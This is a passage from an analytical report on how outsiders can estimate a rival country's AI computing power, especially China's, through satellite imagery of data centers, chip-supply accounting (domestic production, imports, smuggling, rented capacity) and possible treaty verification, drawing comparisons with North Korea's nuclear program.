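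Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for compute every seven. Together these rates imply that compute per megawatt at the largest sites has risen by about 40 percent a year. If a site's compute is growing at the record pace, an estimate based on a three-month-old image would be about a quarter too low.

Fast growth makes a rival's early history less important. If every chip had run continuously at peak speed from the dates in Epoch AI's timelines until 5 December 2026, Horinger would have done 19 million H100-days of work and Colossus 2 would have done 278 million. Horinger's total is again about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 would have done nearly 70 percent of its work after mid-June 2026, when its capacity last doubled. By contrast, North Korea's first load of fuel accounted for more than a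 third of the plutonium it had produced by 2018, so analysts cannot ignore what happened in the 1980s.

The total computation a data center has done leaves no physical record comparable to the reactor's graphite. An inspector with full access could count the chips and read the electricity meters, but would need trustworthy records to know how much computation the chips had done and for what purpose.

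### Partly filled halls and shared use

Cooling equipment gives only an upper limit, as the towers did at Khushab, because the owners may install it before the chips arrive or size it for denser racks later. The Federation of American Scientists points out that analysts can count fans but cannot determine their speed, so they cannot tell the load even when the cooling system is running.

Empty space is a particular problem for estimates of China's computing power. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ fifteenfold. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and puts the total at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. But they also report that vacancy is high even though capacity for AI is short, because developers built much of the older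 stock for many small customers. Converting all 24 gigawatts at Horinger's ratio would give more than 11 million H100e, greatly overstating China's AI compute.

The computers in a full hall may also serve a company other than the hall's owner. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but in May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all of its computing power. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business share Colossus 2. Images cannot show these arrangements, and Epoch AI says the terms for a given site are often secret.

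Renting matters even more when estimating what a country can do. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity and rents nearly all of it. They add that large Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud providers. Adding up every data center in China would leave those chips out. Yongbyon doesn't have this problem, because North Korea keeps the plutonium its reactor makes.

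### Could a large data center be hidden?

Published sources disagree about how easily outsiders can find large data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers of a large site are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce limits on AI, cites earlier work that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic.

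The record so far supports the Federation's caution. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the missing sites are probably not secret, since Epoch AI focuses on the largest ones and acknowledges that the many sites smaller than 100 megawatts could together be significant. But it finds many sites through news reports and permits, which a government could suppress. Its search for Amazon's data centers in Mississippi succeeded because a newspaper had named the area and the buildings matched a known design. Recognizing a building in a known area is much easier than searching a whole country. Kangson was visible to satellites for about 15 years before anyone publicly identified it.

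Counting cooling fans, the usual method, also doesn't work for some designs. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power. A site that discharged its heat into a river would also have no fans to count, and analysts would have the same difficulty measuring its power as they have had at Yongbyon since 2008.

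Infrared images might help with sites like these. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. This pattern would not distinguish AI from other computing, and the Landsat images of Yongbyon show how easily coarse resolution can hide a heat source. Newer commercial satellites produce much sharper images, with resolution as fine as 3.5 meters per pixel.

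A rival could also divide its chips among small sites. It would need at least 17 sites, each below 10 megawatts, to match Horinger's present power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) warns that satellite searches become less useful as developers get better at training one model across many small clusters. Dispersing the chips would not reduce their total number, so it offers less protection against an analyst who starts from the chip supply.

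*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which an undersea cable could easily deliver, and seawater would cool it. At depths like those of existing projects, its heat would probably not show at the surface except in shallow, calm water.

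Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians could not reach a sealed capsule to reseat a loose connection, so the operator would need many spare chips and links. Building the site would also be conspicuous, because it takes skills similar to those needed to build full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, and only perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables.

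Teague and colleagues therefore think a large cluster would more likely be hidden underground or in a site disguised as ordinary industry. Technicians could work there normally, and a factory would account for the power lines. The operator would still have to get rid of 150 to 200 megawatts of heat, about eight to ten times as much as the 5 MWe reactor releases into the Kuryong River. A centrifuge hall gives off only a tiny fraction of that heat, so a cluster of this size would be far harder to conceal than a centrifuge hall.

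## Estimating a rival's computing power from chip supply

Analysts can also count the chips and leave the buildings aside. For a country's computing power, the account has five entries:

**compute available = chips made at home + legal imports + smuggled chips + capacity rented abroad − chips retired or failed**

Estimates from chip supply, like krypton-85 measurements for plutonium, can include sites that nobody has found. China is the best-studied case. Every entry except the last comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, and is in H100-equivalents (H100e).

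### Chips made at home

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory that supplies them with data. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. A shortage of either part limits production, so analysts calculate both limits and take the lower one:

**chips from logic = wafers × dies per wafer × share that work ÷ dies per chip**

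**chips from memory = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip**

They then deduct the chips that fail during packaging, when the factory joins the parts.

The share of dies that work falls sharply as they get larger, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of phone chip dies work at 137 square millimeters, only 12 percent would work at 800 square millimeters.

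At the same defect rate, about 18 percent of the dies for Huawei's Ascend 910C would work, compared with 35 percent of the smaller dies for its newer Ascend 950. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, and each chip uses two dies. One wafer would therefore supply about seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. An analyst who knew exactly how many wafers Huawei had, but not which chip they were used for, could be wrong about the number of chips by a factor of three or more.

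Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 starts from memory, which it considers the tighter limit. For the 910C, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei.
2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. If 20 percent of chips failed in packaging, this used 7.6 million stacks.
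3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would supply 280,000 more 910Cs.
4. Memory that Huawei smuggled in during 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, which makes 430,000.

The result of step 3 is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to errors in either. If Huawei received 70 percent of the stockpile, only 1.5 million stacks would remain, enough for 150,000 chips.

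Epoch AI adds 750,000 Ascend 950s with slower memory and 320,000 with Chinese-made or smuggled HBM. Its total for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. The two totals are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took the 750,000 figure from a press report about Huawei's plans.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 800,000. Kessler may have meant only what Chinese factories could make by themselves. Many of the logic dies in Huawei's 910C chip reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, and its memory reportedly came from South Korea.

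ChinaTalk's total for Chinese-made chips is 904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the total, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and smaller companies supply the rest. Much of the uncertainty is in the conversion to H100e. A chip's rated speed comes from its maker, like the 4 SWU that North Korean engineers claimed for their centrifuges, and the chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips even with Huawei engineers on hand.

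### Legal imports

ChinaTalk has the most confidence in its figures for legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales.

| Chip | Period of sales | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
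| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | From 2024 | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | 463,000 |

The estimate ranges from 395,000 to 570,000 H100 equivalents. Most of that uncertainty is about the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before it began making special versions for China.

The H20 makes up three-quarters of the chips but less than half of the H100e, because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to satisfy export rules. Nvidia also gave it unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk says it may be better than an H100 at running trained AI models, so a count in H100e understates its value for that work.

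Export licenses are a poor substitute for sales records. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had yet allowed China to buy (McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China eleven months after the announcement. An analyst who used the permitted number would have overestimated the chips there by a factor of about 25.

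### Smuggled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024 from press investigations and online sales listings. Later estimates build on it. Among sellers who stated their stock, server listings offered an average of about 1,200 chips and listings for individual cards about 400. This implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warned that the listings were patchy and probably unreliable.

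CNAS's model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reuses this method, gives the inputs as 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips each. Multiplying the low values gives about 8,000 chips, the middle values (75 sellers and about 1,570 chips each) 118,000, and the high values 1.8 million. CNAS drew many random combinations from such ranges and got a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI puts the 90 percent range at 17,000 to 772,000.

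The table converts these estimates into H100e, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses:

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Total to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e, although about a third of them were slower A100s. It also raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

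Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. One follows CNAS and counts sales inside China. The other starts with 12 alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this total to allow for unproven claims, then divides it by the share of all smuggling it thinks has come to light.

Nobody knows what share of smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI puts it between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent. This method's median result, 530,000 H100e, corresponds to about 130,000 H100e detected. The same cases would imply 1.3 million H100e if only 10 percent of smuggling had been detected, and about 165,000 if 80 percent had.

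Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 90 percent of the alleged total. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia audited it in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But Nvidia had told US officials that it visited eight data center operators, and two of those operators said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

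Other evidence has raised estimates. Grunewald cites a report that one Megaspeed executive allegedly helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than Epoch AI's 12 cases combined, though it may overlap with them. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate records to trace three routes, including purchases by universities.

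Trade statistics can help check smuggling estimates even when smugglers aren't caught. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to hide them from customs. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. This figure is consistent with Epoch AI's range but doesn't narrow it much, because it covers only one route.

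The highest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis, where Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be 1.0 million H100e if the chips were all H100s, at 1.5 kilowatts each, or 1.7 million if they were all B200s, at 2.2 kilowatts each. The three also point out that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

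The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. Nanos and colleagues argue that the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia have too high an average price, $350,000 to $450,000, for ordinary machines. The price is good evidence that many are AI servers, but only the firm's clients can see most of the data behind the 1.5-gigawatt total. That total extends into 2026, so it does not directly contradict Epoch AI's lower figure.

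### Capacity rented abroad

Until November 2026, American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power went to Chinese customers, and none would say.

ChinaTalk therefore assigned a range to each known or reported cluster and added a multiplier for clusters it had missed. Its median estimate is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance.

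*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) starts from total chip sales to estimate an upper limit on what Chinese companies could have rented. Of about 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, cloud providers held about 16 million. Subtracting what American AI companies use leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave about 9 million for rent. King thinks the true figure for Chinese companies is probably closer to the 670,000 H100e in public reports.

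Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because signals take too long to reach the chips, but a training run needs fast connections between the chips themselves. The chips can all be in one building in Malaysia while the engineers send instructions from Beijing.

It can also be unclear which entry chips belong under. Megaspeed's missing chips count as smuggled if they are in China, but as rented if they are in Southeast Asia and used by Alibaba, which has rented from the company. Counting them under both entries would overstate the total, but choosing the wrong one would not.

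Rented capacity can disappear faster than any other kind. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nanos and colleagues report that some data center operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. An estimate of rented capacity from early 2026 may now be well out of date.

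### Chips that fail or grow old

ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out. The unexpected stops in Meta's Llama 3 training run give a rough upper limit on the burnout rate. If every stop had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 17 percent of its chips in a year. Technicians can repair the causes of many such stops, so the real loss should be much lower.

Chip retirement makes little difference so far because most of the chips are new. China's legal imports before 2024 come to about 218,000 H100e, and scrapping all of them would remove less than 8 percent of ChinaTalk's total.

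Old chips may still work, but they soon become a small part of total computing power, which is one of the largest differences from plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a kilogram that North Korea separated in 1990 is still nearly a kilogram. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If analysts had misjudged the stock by 30 percent at the start of that year but counted the new chips correctly, their error would have fallen to 10 percent of the total by the end.

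Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate had always held, chips more than three years old would account for only about 6 percent of all the computing power ever sold. Early purchases matter somewhat more for China because export controls have slowed its recent purchases.

### Adding up the account

The table, in thousands of H100e, combines ChinaTalk's figures for the end of 2025 with Epoch AI's newer estimate of smuggling. The central case treats 5 percent of the chips in China as retired, the low case 10 percent and the high case none.

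| Entry | Low | Central | High | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made at home | 560 | 904 | 1,100 | 16% |
| Legal imports | 395 | 463 | 570 | 5% |
| Smuggled | 290 | 660 | 1,600 | 39% |
| Rented abroad | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 | 36% |
| Retired or failed | −125 | −101 | 0 | 4% |
| Total | 1,720 | 2,952 | 5,070 | 100% |

Smuggling contributes most to the range, followed closely by rented capacity. Together they account for three-quarters of it. If King's ceiling of 9 million replaced ChinaTalk's high figure for rented capacity, the high total would exceed 12 million and nearly all the uncertainty would come from rented capacity.

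ChinaTalk's own total is 2.8 million H100e, and it describes the range of 1.8 to 4.8 million as a 90 percent confidence interval. Those limits are almost exactly the sums of all the low figures and all the high figures, but the entries are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the 90 percent range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

A companion article from ChinaTalk estimated demand instead, meaning how much computing power China's AI industry needs. It also reached about 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors compared results only after finishing. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the ChinaTalk author described the demand method as less precise and allowed that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

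Published estimates of national shares differ mainly because they include different categories of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e. That estimate includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's figures for the same chips add up to about 1.2 million H100e.

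Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later estimated from customs records and domestic production that about 10 percent of all AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The table's three entries for chips physically in China add up to about 2 million H100e, also about 10 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The match is only approximate because the customs figures run into 2026.

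China's chip supply is already shifting toward Chinese-made chips. Huawei's 2026 output would add almost as much computing power as all Chinese-made chips up to the end of 2025, while the licensed H200s would add only the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s.

### Why chips are easier to trace than centrifuge parts

Estimating computing power from chip supply resembles Albright's attempt to estimate the size of North Korea's centrifuge program from its purchases. In both cases, analysts count components and estimate how many finished machines they would make. But centrifuge parts and materials such as maraging steel, bearings and magnets have many ordinary uses and many sellers, most of which publish nothing about their customers.

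Advanced chips come from far fewer places than centrifuge parts. Nvidia designs most of the ones China wants, TSMC makes their logic dies, and Nvidia's HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Analysts can therefore start from a fairly reliable world total, which nobody has for centrifuge parts, and subtract what known buyers bought, as King did.

Even when only a few companies make a part, analysts can lose track of it once it passes through intermediaries. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through another company. Analysts also lose their best records when a country learns to make the parts itself, as North Korea may have done with rotor materials. Epoch AI cites a forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. By then, estimates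 of Huawei's output will depend much more on what analysts can learn about factories inside China.

### What declarations, registers and inspections could add

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviewed how states had checked three kinds of nuclear agreement. It concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI agreement would pose problems no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. The preparation includes finding ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets. Baker also recommends setting up an incomplete verification system early, so that governments can close the gaps quickly if they later agree to.

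A declaration would list a country's chips and where they are. A register would record each chip's serial number when it leaves the factory, and every later change of owner. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the listed chips. If 5 percent were missing, a sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip more than 99 percent of the time.

Chip accounts would be easier to check in one respect than South Africa's uranium accounts, where a tiny error in measuring the tails could hide enough uranium for a bomb. Chips are separate objects, so a complete count has no such measurement error.

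The United States has part of such a system. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It exempts qualifying American-owned recipients, but exporters must report shipments to them. CNAS has outlined a broader requirement to notify the government about AI chips. ChinaTalk has called for cloud companies to identify their customers, which would help account for rented capacity, though it acknowledges concerns about privacy and the companies' legal liability.

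The main objection is that the information would come from the people with the most to hide. In 2025 testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen pointed out that a Chinese company admitting to using H100s would be confessing to activity illegal under American law. He also described how smugglers had deceived inspectors who checked servers by their serial numbers. Inspectors who sample from a declared list also cannot find chips that were never on it.

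In the Megaspeed audit, Nvidia was looking for chips it had sold and had a commercial interest in finding them. Independent inspectors would be more credible, but neither China nor the companies would readily let them into their data centers. An American register would also leave out Huawei's chips unless China agreed to take part.

Even an honest declaration can be hard to use if it does not define its units. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). That is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure counts 16-bit operations, not far below the table's 2 million for chips in China, but only 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit operations.

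A register also could not easily cover chips that smugglers have already moved. This gap would matter less than a similar gap for plutonium, because if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold before the register began would make up only about 6 percent of the world total three years later.
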